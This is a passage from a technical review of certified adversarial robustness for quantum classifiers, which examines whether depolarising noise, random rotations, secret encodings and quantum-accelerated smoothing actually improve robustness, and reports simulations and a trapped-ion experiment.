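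The converse also holds when the defender knows only the top score and assumes all remaining probability goes to one other class. If the minimum is below 50%, Weber and colleagues can construct a classifier that gives the original state the same score but labels the altered state differently. The condition is therefore tight for two classes. They leave open whether it is tight for several classes when the defender has a smaller upper bound on the runner-up's score.

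For pure states, whose amplitudes are fully known, the condition has a simple geometric form. A pure state is an arrow of length 1. Let a be the angle between this arrow and the nearest state that gets the top label with certainty. The top score y is then cos²(a). An attack that turns the arrow by an angle b has a trace distance of sin(b), and the worst such attack lowers the score to cos²(a + b). This stays above one half as long as a + b is below 45 degrees, so the certified trace distance is

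sin(45° − a) = √(½ − √(y × (1 − y)))

For a score of 90%, a is 18.4 degrees, so the attacker has to turn the arrow by 26.6 degrees, a trace distance of 0.447. In an example by Weber and colleagues, the attack turns a single qubit by 30 degrees, a trace distance of 0.5. The best test then has a second error rate of only 44%, and they show a classifier that mislabels the altered qubit.

They also express the condition through the fidelity of the two states, which for pure states is cos²(b). It runs from 1 for identical states to 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones. With two classes, the label is safe while the fidelity exceeds

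½ + √(y × (1 − y))

which is 0.8 for a score of 90%. In this form the condition is tight for partly random states too.

A simpler radius, in trace distance, covers every kind of state. An attack of trace distance t can lower the top score by at most t and raise the runner-up's score by at most t. The label is therefore safe while t is below

(top score − runner-up's score) / 2

With two classes this radius is y − ½, or 0.4 for a score of 90%. The radius for pure states is a little larger, but y − ½ is exact for partly random inputs. For example, suppose a qubit is a random mixture that reads 0 with probability 90% and 1 with probability 10%. An attack that turns it into an even mixture makes the two scores equal, and it changes the state by a trace distance of exactly 0.4.

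### Why the quantum case needs no added noise

None of these formulas contains p. An ordinary neural network can jump from a score of 0 to a score of 1 between two almost identical images, so a high score on one image doesn't guarantee a high score on similar ones. Smoothing removes the jumps by adding noise, and the defender usually has to train the network to tolerate it. A quantum measurement has no such jumps, because the trace distance between two states limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between them. Weber and colleagues draw this contrast and note that their certificate requires no training under noise.

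The limit applies to quantum states, however, and a small change to the input can still change the encoded state a lot. With one qubit per pixel, changing every MNIST pixel by 0.01 produces a trace distance of 0.42. This exceeds the simple radius for a score of 90% and is only slightly below the larger radius for pure states.

The privacy argument could also have done without noise. It gives no finite ε without noise only because Du and colleagues set δ to zero. A noise-free quantum classifier satisfies the definition of quantum differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = t, because no set of outcomes can change its probability by more than t. PixelDP's condition then becomes

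top score > runner-up's score + 2t

which is the simple radius again.

### Three radii for the same noise

Weber and colleagues went on to add depolarising noise to their own method. They compare three certified trace distances for a one-qubit input and two classes. If s is the top score after the noise, the privacy argument of Du and colleagues gives

(p / (2 × (1 − p))) × (√(s/(1 − s)) − 1)

and the simple argument gives

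(2s − 1) / (2 × (1 − p))

The third radius comes from hypothesis testing and has a longer formula. It is larger than the other two at every noise level Weber and colleagues plot. All three radii grow with p for a given s, and the researchers conclude that depolarising noise can enhance their guarantee.

But holding the noisy score s fixed while the noise level p varies means comparing different inputs. A noisy score of 60% corresponds to a noise-free score of 61% at p = 0.1, 70% at p = 0.5 and 100% at p = 0.8. The simple radius rises from 0.11 to 0.20 to 0.50 across these cases because the inputs become easier to classify.

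A defender wants to know what noise does to one particular input. To find out, substitute s = p/2 + (1 − p) × y, where y is that input's noise-free score. Weber and colleagues do not make this substitution, but it follows directly from their formulas. The simple radius becomes

y − ½

for every p. The noise shrinks the gap between the scores by a factor of 1 − p and shrinks the attacker's effect on them by the same factor, so the two cancel.

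The hypothesis-testing radius becomes √(½ − √(y × (1 − y))), the same as without noise. A second branch of the formula applies when the noise is strong and the prediction is very confident, and it never gives a larger radius. For an input with y = 1 at p = 0.5, the radius falls from 0.71 to 0.61. It falls because the formula also has to cover classifiers whose outcomes are unequal in size, and noise can change the labels those classifiers assign.

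The privacy radius does depend on p, but for two classes it is always smaller than y − ½. The proof is short. Write B for the ratio s/(1 − s). For any B above 1,

√B − 1 < (B − 1)/2 = (2s − 1) / (2 × (1 − s))

The noise gives the losing class a score of at least p/2, so 2 × (1 − s) is at least p. Since 2s − 1 equals (1 − p) × (2y − 1), it follows that

√B − 1 < (1 − p) × (2y − 1) / p

Multiplying both sides by p/(2 × (1 − p)) turns the left side into the privacy radius and the right side into y − ½. The same steps work for more than two classes if the outcomes are equal in size and y − ½ is replaced by half the gap between the two highest noise-free scores.

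The table applies the formulas to the iris flower, which has a noise-free score of 58.92%, and to a more confident prediction with a score of 90%.

| Noise p | Privacy radius, y = 58.92% | Simple radius, y = 58.92% | Privacy radius, y = 90% | Simple radius, y = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.089 | none | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.264 | 0.400 |
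| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.376 | 0.400 |

As p approaches 1, the privacy radius approaches y − ½ without reaching it. This growth is a loose bound getting closer to a radius that the classifier already had without noise, though Du and colleagues present it as increasing robustness. The 2026 survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* still reports that depolarising noise has been shown to improve robustness against adversarial attacks.

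### The cost in runs

All these radii assume exact scores. With a finite number of runs, the noisy classifier is worse than the noise-free one. Weber and colleagues take the share of runs that returned the winning class and, like PixelDP, subtract a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality. They abstain if the result is one half or less. For 10,000 runs and an error rate of 0.001, the margin is 1.9 percentage points.

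Noise does not change this margin, but the defender has to divide by 1 − p to get from the noisy score back to the radius, and this enlarges the margin too. The certified radius is therefore

y − ½ − margin/(1 − p)

on average.

| Noise p | Noisy score of the iris flower | Certified radius from 10,000 runs | Runs needed for the same precision as at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.9% | 0.071 | 1 times |
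| 0.1 | 58.0% | 0.069 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 0.052 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 50.9% | none | 100 times |

At p = 0.9, the defender needs about 43,000 runs before the simple radius rises above zero. The privacy radius loses precision in the same way, so strong noise brings it close to y − ½ only if the defender can do enough runs.

Sampling causes errors even without noise. In *Hierarchical quantum classifiers* (2018), a classifier for two iris species was 100% accurate with exact probabilities, but averaged 96.5% when a vote over a finite number of measurements decided each prediction. With depolarising noise up to a strength of 0.07, the average stayed above 95%. Stronger noise lowered the average and made the results vary more between trials.

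### Tests on seven classification tasks

In *Quantum Neural Networks Under Depolarization Noise*, Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023) tested the claim on more data than the original experiment's 40 iris flowers. They trained simulated quantum classifiers on flowers, diabetes records, breast cancer records and images, adding depolarising noise only at prediction. The digit images were reduced to 16 by 16 pixels to fit into the amplitudes of eight qubits. They attacked the classifiers with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, limiting the largest change to any input value. The simulation gave exact probabilities, so sampling error could not affect the results.

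The table shows the accuracy of the noise-free classifiers on unaltered inputs, then the average certified trace distance in hundredths. Winderl and colleagues computed this distance from the noisy scores using the privacy formula.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy | Certified, p = 0.1 | Certified, p = 0.5 | Certified, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2 | 100% | 4.18 | 5.96 | 1.09 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 91.2% | 6.21 | 5.19 | 0.93 |
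| Diabetes | 2 | 67.1% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 9 | 2 | 99.6% | 2.43 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, four digits | 4 | 90.4% | 1.04 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| MNIST, all digits | 10 | 80.0% | 0.21 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 2 | 82.5% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

(Misclassified inputs count as negative, so an average can fall below zero.)

Most of these distances collapsed as p increased, whereas they should have grown if the noise had acted on the whole state. This is probably because the simulated noise consisted of errors on single qubits, which the p in the formula does not describe correctly. In the convention of Winderl and colleagues, a qubit is completely random at p = 0.75, but in the formula this happens at p = 1.

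The accuracies confirm that the lemma did not apply. With exact probabilities, whole-state noise cannot change any label, but accuracy without an attack on the two CIFAR-10 classes fell from 82.5% to 79% at p = 0.1 and to 49% at p = 0.5. These experiments test a more realistic kind of noise, which can change labels and might in principle have improved robustness, so they don't contradict the theorem of Du and colleagues.

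Depolarising noise helped very little. Winderl and colleagues found no gain in accuracy under attack when classifying four or ten digits, and no significant gain for two. On the CIFAR-10 classes, an attack of size 0.03 left the noise-free classifier with 56% accuracy and the classifier with noise at p = 0.1 with 58%. The test set had 200 images, so the noisy classifier got four more right under attack, but it had got seven fewer right before the attack.

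On the flowers and the two sets of medical records, noise raised accuracy under large attacks, typically when accuracy was near or below 50%. Winderl and colleagues doubt that this is useful in practice. A classifier that ignores its input is right about half the time when two classes are equally common, and no attack can lower its accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier behaved this way at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, with 49% accuracy both before and after the attack. An attack can push a working classifier's accuracy far below 50%, which makes a useless classifier look more robust by comparison.

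The result for many classes is weaker evidence against noise than it seems, because neither adversarial training nor training on inputs with random noise made these networks more robust. Adding depolarising noise to adversarially trained networks also brought no improvement on two digits. The circuits may have been too limited for any defence to work, and Winderl and colleagues mention limited capacity as one explanation.

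### Noise during training

Noise can still affect robustness by changing what a classifier learns. Filardo trained a simulated four-qubit network to detect attacks in network traffic records, with and without depolarising noise on every qubit after each layer. The network trained with noise also had noise at prediction time. The table gives average accuracy over seven training runs on the NSL-KDD dataset.

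| Test | No noise | Trained and run with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered records | 94.1% | 91.8% |
| 20-step PGD, largest change 0.3 | 62.4% | 79.0% |
| 20-step PGD, l2 size 0.5 | 59.8% | 68.8% |

The second row shows a gain of nearly 17 points, but the training runs varied so widely that it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The gain in the last row is not significant. The clearest difference was in the worst cases. Under the stronger l-infinity attack, accuracy never fell below 50% with noise, but without it, accuracy fell below 50% in two of the seven runs and to about 20% in one of those.

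Filardo attributes the gain to training and argues that adding noise only at prediction would not make a finished model more robust. Attacks such as PGD follow the sign of the gradient, which stays the same when the gradient shrinks by a positive factor. The experiment cannot separate the effect of training noise from that of prediction noise, because the noisy network had both. But noise on the whole state leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so adding it only at prediction has no effect on any attack.

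Filardo suggests that the smaller gradient may still help against l2 attacks, where its size matters, but the noise also shrinks the gap between the scores. With whole-state noise, the attacker needs exactly the same change to the input to reverse the label as without noise.

The benefit was much smaller on a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, with three training runs. Noise raised accuracy under the l-infinity attack from 40.9% to 45.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered records from 87.2% to 79.3%. Under the same kind of attack, a small classical neural network reached 55.3% with no defence and 70.6% with adversarial training. A classical network would therefore be a better choice for anyone who wants a robust traffic classifier.

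### The case for leaving the noise in

A weaker claim in defence of the original result is correct. Quantum hardware is already noisy, and removing the noise takes extra qubits or computation. Du and colleagues point out that if all the noise is depolarising, a classifier needs only more runs, not error correction, and the number of runs does not depend on the dimension of the state. A certificate computed from the noisy scores is also valid.

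For other kinds of noise, Weber and colleagues offer a check that uses only the noisy input and treats hardware noise as another perturbation the classifier has to withstand. If the hardware prepares states with a known minimum fidelity to the intended ones, and that minimum exceeds a threshold computed from the measured scores, the intended state would have had the same label. For a measured score of 90%, the threshold is 0.8.

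A defender who computes a radius from noisy scores must not overestimate the noise. Both the simple and the privacy formula give a larger radius for a larger p at the same measured score. The iris flower's noisy score of 54.5% at p = 0.5 corresponds to a simple radius of 0.089. If the defender believed p was 0.8, the formula would give 0.223, and attacks well inside that distance could change the label. Using p = 0 is always safe, but it gives a radius of only 0.045 here. The noise estimate matters on real devices, where several kinds of noise act together. In *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*, Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) computed the privacy radius from scores measured on hardware and found that bit and phase errors made the results deviate from the theory.

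The effect on accuracy is equally simple when the classifier measures each input only once. Nana Liu, a co-author of both the original paper and the hypothesis-testing paper, derives it in a later work. According to Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, a two-class classifier with a noise-free accuracy of A has an accuracy under depolarising noise of

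(1 − p) × A + p/2

if the two classes are equally common. At p = 0.5, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 70% and one with 80% falls to 65%. The better classifier stays better at every noise level, so a designer never has to give up noise-free accuracy to do well under this noise. Liu contrasts this with bit flips. If the measured bit flips more than half the time, the classifier that was more accurate without noise becomes the less accurate one.

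Liu calls accuracy on perturbed inputs "robustness accuracy", and in this formula the perturbation is the random noise itself. The lack of a trade-off therefore means only that depolarising noise does no lasting damage to a good classifier, not that it protects against an attacker, who chooses the perturbation.

Depolarising noise can still slow an attacker who has to estimate gradients from a finite number of measurements. It shrinks the differences between scores, so the attack takes about 1/(1 − p)² times as many queries. The defender needs more measurements by the same factor for every prediction. In *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025), a 20-qubit network withstood attacks better than a classical one, and the paper suggests that the noisy hardware masked the gradients. Masking makes gradients hard to measure but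 does not remove the adversarial examples. If the noise is depolarising and acts on the whole state, an attacker with a description of the circuit can compute an attack on a noise-free simulation, and it will work unchanged on the noisy device.

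## Random rotations, random encodings and tests on quantum hardware

Depolarising noise on the whole state cannot add robustness because it leaves every label unchanged. Noise that affects some inputs more than others can change labels, so it could move the decision boundary away from the inputs that matter.

A single qubit can show the difference. Physicists draw its states as points in a ball of radius 1, with the completely random state at the centre. The trace distance between two states is half the straight-line distance between their points. A two-class classifier measures the qubit along some direction, and its decision boundary is the plane through the centre perpendicular to that direction.

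Depolarising noise pulls every point straight towards the centre, so no point crosses the plane. Random rotations about the x-axis, equally likely in both directions, keep the x-coordinate and shrink the other two on average. Suppose the classifier measures along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the rotations halve the y- and z-coordinates.

| Input state | Score without noise | Score with noise | Distance to the boundary without noise | Distance to the boundary with noise |
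|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 80% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 90% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The distances are trace distances. The noise makes the first input more robust and the second less robust. It also changes the label of a state such as (−0.7, 0, 0.7), whose score falls from 57% to 43%.

But the defender could get the same boundary without noise by measuring along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.4). This would also leave wider gaps between the scores, so each prediction would take fewer runs. With more qubits and two classes, some noise-free measurement always gives the same labels with gaps at least as wide, although its circuit may be hard to find or build. Uneven noise can improve a particular trained classifier, but a fair test must also compare the noisy classifier with good noise-free ones.

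### Random rotations on every qubit

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise*, proposed random qubit rotations as a quantum counterpart of Gaussian smoothing. An ordinary computer draws a random angle for each input qubit, and the circuit rotates the qubit about the x-axis by that angle before classifying the input. The classifier needs no retraining.

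They follow the privacy argument of Du and colleagues. If w is the smallest permitted strength of the rotations, n the number of qubits and t the size of the attack in trace distance, their privacy parameter is

ε = ln(1 + t / w^n)

With B as the ratio of the two noisy scores, the certified trace distance is

(√B − 1) × w^n

The certified distance becomes tiny as qubits are added. For noisy scores of 80% and 20%, B is 4, so with w = 0.1 the certificate covers a distance of 0.001 for three qubits and 0.0000000001 for ten. The noise-free argument, which takes half the gap between the two scores, certifies a distance of 0.3 from the same scores. That argument remains valid here because rotating two states cannot increase the trace distance between them.

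The proof also has a gap, because it requires the noise to give every class a score of at least w^n on every input, and a rotation about the x-axis does not move a qubit that already lies on that axis. If the classifier measures along the x-axis, one class scores zero on such a state, with or without the noise, and no finite ε exists. Huang and colleagues' circuit diagram of the noise shows a qubit prepared in this state before the rotation. For classifiers that do meet the minimum score, the inequality from the previous section shows that the privacy radius is always smaller than half the gap between the noisy scores.

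A separate lemma is meant to show that the noise preserves the label. It requires the noise-free score of the winning class to exceed (1 + h)^n / 2, where h is the tangent of the largest rotation angle and n is the number of qubits. At h = 0.1, the score must exceed 67% for three qubits and 107% for eight. Since no score can exceed 100%, the lemma covers no input in the eight-qubit case.

Huang and colleagues encoded data with three features in three qubits and simulated the noise of a 7-qubit IBM device. They drew the angles uniformly between zero and a maximum of 22.5, 1.4 or 0.005 degrees. They found little difference in test accuracy between the noisy and noise-free classifiers and concluded that the model would be certifiably robust.

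The experiment does not support that conclusion. Because the angles could be arbitrarily close to zero, w was zero, and so was the certified distance. The noise was also very weak. On average, random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees have the same effect as a fixed rotation of 11.25 degrees followed by a roughly 0.3% chance of flipping the qubit. Huang and colleagues did not attack the classifier or compare their certificate with a noise-free one, so they did not measure any gain in robustness.

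### Secret random encodings

Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings*, hide a random encoding from the attacker. Alice prepares a quantum state for Bob to classify. The two share a secret codebook of random circuits. Before sending the state, Alice applies one of these circuits, E, and she tells Bob which one she used. Bob reverses E before classifying the state. Eve, the attacker, can alter the state on its way to Bob but doesn't know E.

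If Eve applies an operation U, the state that reaches Bob's classifier has gone through E, then U, then the reverse of E. Without an attack, E and its reverse cancel, so the defence does not reduce accuracy. With an attack, the classifier receives a scrambled version of U, and Eve cannot tell which small change would increase the error.

Gong and colleagues prove this for codebooks that are random enough to match the first two moments of a completely random circuit. At Eve's starting point, where U does nothing, the gradient of the loss averages exactly zero over the codebook. For ordinary gates and a loss between −1 and 1, its variance is at most about 2/d, where d = 2^n. With ten qubits the typical gradient is therefore at most about 0.044, and this bound halves with every two added qubits.

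The gradient shrinks as 1/√d, the same rate as the size of the smallest harmful attack. They also argue that the gradient vanishes faster than the attack, at a rate of 1/d, but that is the rate for the variance.

An attacker who averages gradients over the randomness, as Athalye and colleagues did, gains nothing here because the mean gradient is zero. The same assumption about the codebook also implies a stronger result, that any fixed operation U becomes depolarising noise on the whole state when averaged over all the encoders. If Alice picks a fresh encoder for every run and the classes divide the measurement results equally, Eve can weaken the signal until Bob needs far more runs or gets no usable answer, but she effectively cannot steer him to a class of her choice.

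All of this depends on secrecy, because if Eve knows E, she can reverse it, apply the attack that works on the undefended classifier, and then apply E again. If Alice reuses one encoder and Eve can see Bob's results, Eve can estimate the gradient for that encoder by experiment. For ten qubits this takes roughly 500 runs per direction, which is manageable, but the number doubles with each extra qubit.

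Choosing at random from a list of classifiers that the attacker knows gives much less protection. West and colleagues describe a theoretical result that a single perturbation can fool all of k independent quantum classifiers, with a size that grows only logarithmically with k.

The defence also protects only against changes made between Alice and Bob. If someone alters a photograph before Alice encodes it, E and its reverse cancel and the classifier receives the adversarial example intact. The scheme therefore protects data in transit, much as encryption does, but the classifier remains vulnerable to the same adversarial examples. The earlier noise defences are meant for changes to the input itself and need no lasting secret.

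The number of gates in a completely scrambling encoder grows as n². Gong and colleagues reduce this growth to n by scrambling small blocks of qubits separately, and prove that the gradients still vanish exponentially. The proof assumes that each of Eve's basic operations acts on every block. The theorem therefore doesn't cover rotations of a single qubit, which are among the most common gates, because they act on only one block.

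The classifiers were simulated with 4 to 14 qubits on the task of identifying phases of a magnetic material, and the variance of the gradients fell exponentially for both kinds of encoder. Gong and colleagues measured only the gradients and did not run an attack or test the scheme on hardware.

Their second proposal uses quantum error correction, which spreads each qubit of data over several physical qubits so that the system can repair an error on any one of them. Here Eve changes a share τ of the physical qubits. She does not know which of them belong together, so she seldom hits two in the same group. With n₀ physical qubits per qubit of data, the share of data qubits that she damages is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

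n₀ × (n₀ − 1) × τ² / δ

The smallest code that corrects any single error has n₀ = 5. With this code and δ = 0.1, the formula becomes 200τ², which is less than τ only if Eve changes fewer than 0.5% of the qubits. If she changes 0.1%, the damaged share falls to 0.02%. Repeating the encoding in several levels reduces it further. Gong and colleagues state that the code must stay secret, and that a known code makes the classifier more vulnerable because it gives Eve a larger system to attack.

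*Adversarial robustness guarantees for quantum classifiers* (2026) also relies on a limit on the attacker, in this case limited computing power. It uses tools from many-body physics to show that quantum properties of a learning algorithm can, in certain scenarios, guarantee robustness against attackers who have only classical resources. The guarantee does not come from added noise, and it would not cover an attacker with a quantum computer.

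### Using a quantum computer to speed up smoothing

Quantum computers could also reduce the number of times the defender has to run the base classifier in ordinary smoothing. Random sampling needs about 1/e² runs to estimate a vote share to within e, while a quantum method called amplitude estimation needs about 1/e.

*Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) applies randomized smoothing to binary data, such as black-and-white images, using noise that flips each bit at random. The method has four steps.

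1. A circuit prepares a superposition of all possible noisy copies. The squared amplitude of each copy is its probability under the noise.
2. A quantum version of the base classifier reverses the sign of the amplitude of every copy that it assigns to the class in question.
3. A further operation combines with this sign change to rotate the state by an angle 2θ, where sin²θ is the vote share of the class.
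4. Phase estimation, a standard quantum routine, applies the rotation many times and reads off θ.

With T calls to the classifier, the estimate has at least an 81% chance of being within π/T + π²/T² of the true share. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median to make an error less likely. The proof by Wollschläger and colleagues uses 118 repetitions to reach an error rate of 0.001, but an exact calculation shows that 21 are enough. The table uses 21 and compares the method with random sampling under Hoeffding's inequality.

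| Precision of the vote share | Calls by random sampling | Calls by amplitude estimation | Calls in a row within one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 38,000 | 11,000 | 512 |
| 0.1 points | 3.8 million | 86,000 | 4,096 |
| 0.01 points | 380 million | 690,000 | 32,768 |

The quantum method has a small advantage at low precision, and with 118 repetitions it would need more calls than random sampling in the first row. High precision is useful mainly for certifying large radii, where the defender has to rule out rare wrong votes.

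The last column shows why this is out of reach for current hardware. An ordinary defender can run the noisy copies separately and in parallel on many machines, but amplitude estimation must make all its calls one after another on the same quantum state. Even if the classifier took only 1,000 gates, 4,096 calls would take about four million, and an uncorrected error could spoil the result. A modern image classifier would take far more gates, and the computer would have to run it as a reversible quantum circuit. The method would therefore need large-scale error correction.

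Wollschläger and colleagues tested the idea on a simulator. In one task they classified small handwritten digits as "4" or "not 4", and let the noise and the attacker flip only 17 chosen pixels, which gives 131,072 possible copies of each image. They used a stand-in that already stored the classifier's answer for every copy, rather than building the classifier as a quantum circuit. With 7 qubits to record the angle, the certificates came close to the exact ones. For the numbers of calls they tried, the quantum method had larger errors than random sampling, but its error fell faster as the number of calls grew. From how fast each error fell, they estimated that random sampling needs about N^1.92 calls where the quantum method needs N, close to the N² that theory predicts.

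Sahdev and Kumar had earlier proposed the same approach for Gaussian smoothing. Gaussian noise is continuous, so a quantum computer has to approximate it with a finite set of values. Wollschläger and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate is a lower limit on the vote share under the approximate noise, but not necessarily under the true noise. The certificate could therefore be too large, so they work with discrete data instead. Winderl and colleagues add that the phase estimation required by Sahdev and Kumar's proposal is not feasible on today's noisy devices.

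In *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024) get the same quadratic saving with Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method. Their noise changes a limited number of bits in the encoded data, and they stress that the certificate is meaningful only if the noise suits the encoding.

These methods all estimate the same vote share as ordinary smoothing, so none of them makes a classifier more robust. They certify a larger radius only to the extent that their estimate is more precise.

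### One trapped ion and 100 images

Jin and colleagues ran their quantum classifiers on a single trapped-ion qubit. They entered the data repeatedly as rotations of the qubit, interspersed with trained rotations, which lets one qubit handle more than a few numbers.

They compared two designs. The first used an ordinary computer to reduce each MNIST image to a few features through principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. The second was a convolutional design that fed the raw pixels to the qubit patch by patch. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by trial and error, produced the adversarial images. In their example, it changed pixel values by 12.6% on average. For a 28-by-28 image, this is an l2 distance of at least 3.5, larger than any radius in the ImageNet results above.

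The table gives accuracy with and without device noise. Results marked with an asterisk come from the actual ion and are each based on 100 images. The other noisy results come from a simulation of the device.

| Design and task | Unaltered, no noise | Unaltered, with noise | Attacked, no noise | Attacked, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, digits 0 and 1 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 45.1% | 45.2% |
| PCA, digits 0 to 2 | 93.3% | 64.1% | 48.0% | 44.0% |
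| Convolutional, digits 0 and 1 | 98.3% | 92.0%* | 90.0% | 88.0%* |
| Convolutional, digits 0 to 2 | 94.1% | 93.5% | 82.0% | 78.1% |

The convolutional design accounts for the robustness, since it raised accuracy under attack by 45 points on two digits without any noise. But it also had 90 trainable parameters instead of 9, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the convolution. The comparison also does not show how either design would do against a stronger attack, such as one that follows the gradient.

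Device noise changed accuracy under attack by between −4 and +0.1 points. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images in every row, by as much as 29 points for PCA on three digits. With 100 images, each hardware figure has a margin of error of five or six points, so the drop from 92% to 88% under attack could be chance, as could the difference between 90% and 88%. Still, the table contains no evidence that the noise helped.

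Jin and colleagues also computed certificates from the scores they measured on the ion. Of the 100 unaltered images, 88 received a certificate, and the classifier labeled 83 of those correctly and 5 incorrectly. It also mislabeled 3 of the 12 uncertified images. A certified label can be wrong because the certificate guarantees only that the label is stable.

These certificates use the fidelity condition that Weber and colleagues derived from hypothesis testing, and this condition requires no added noise. The certificates hold only for limited changes to the quantum state, but the attacker in this experiment changed pixels, which enter the circuit many times as rotation angles. To certify an image against altered pixels, the defender would also need to bound how far those changes can move the state.
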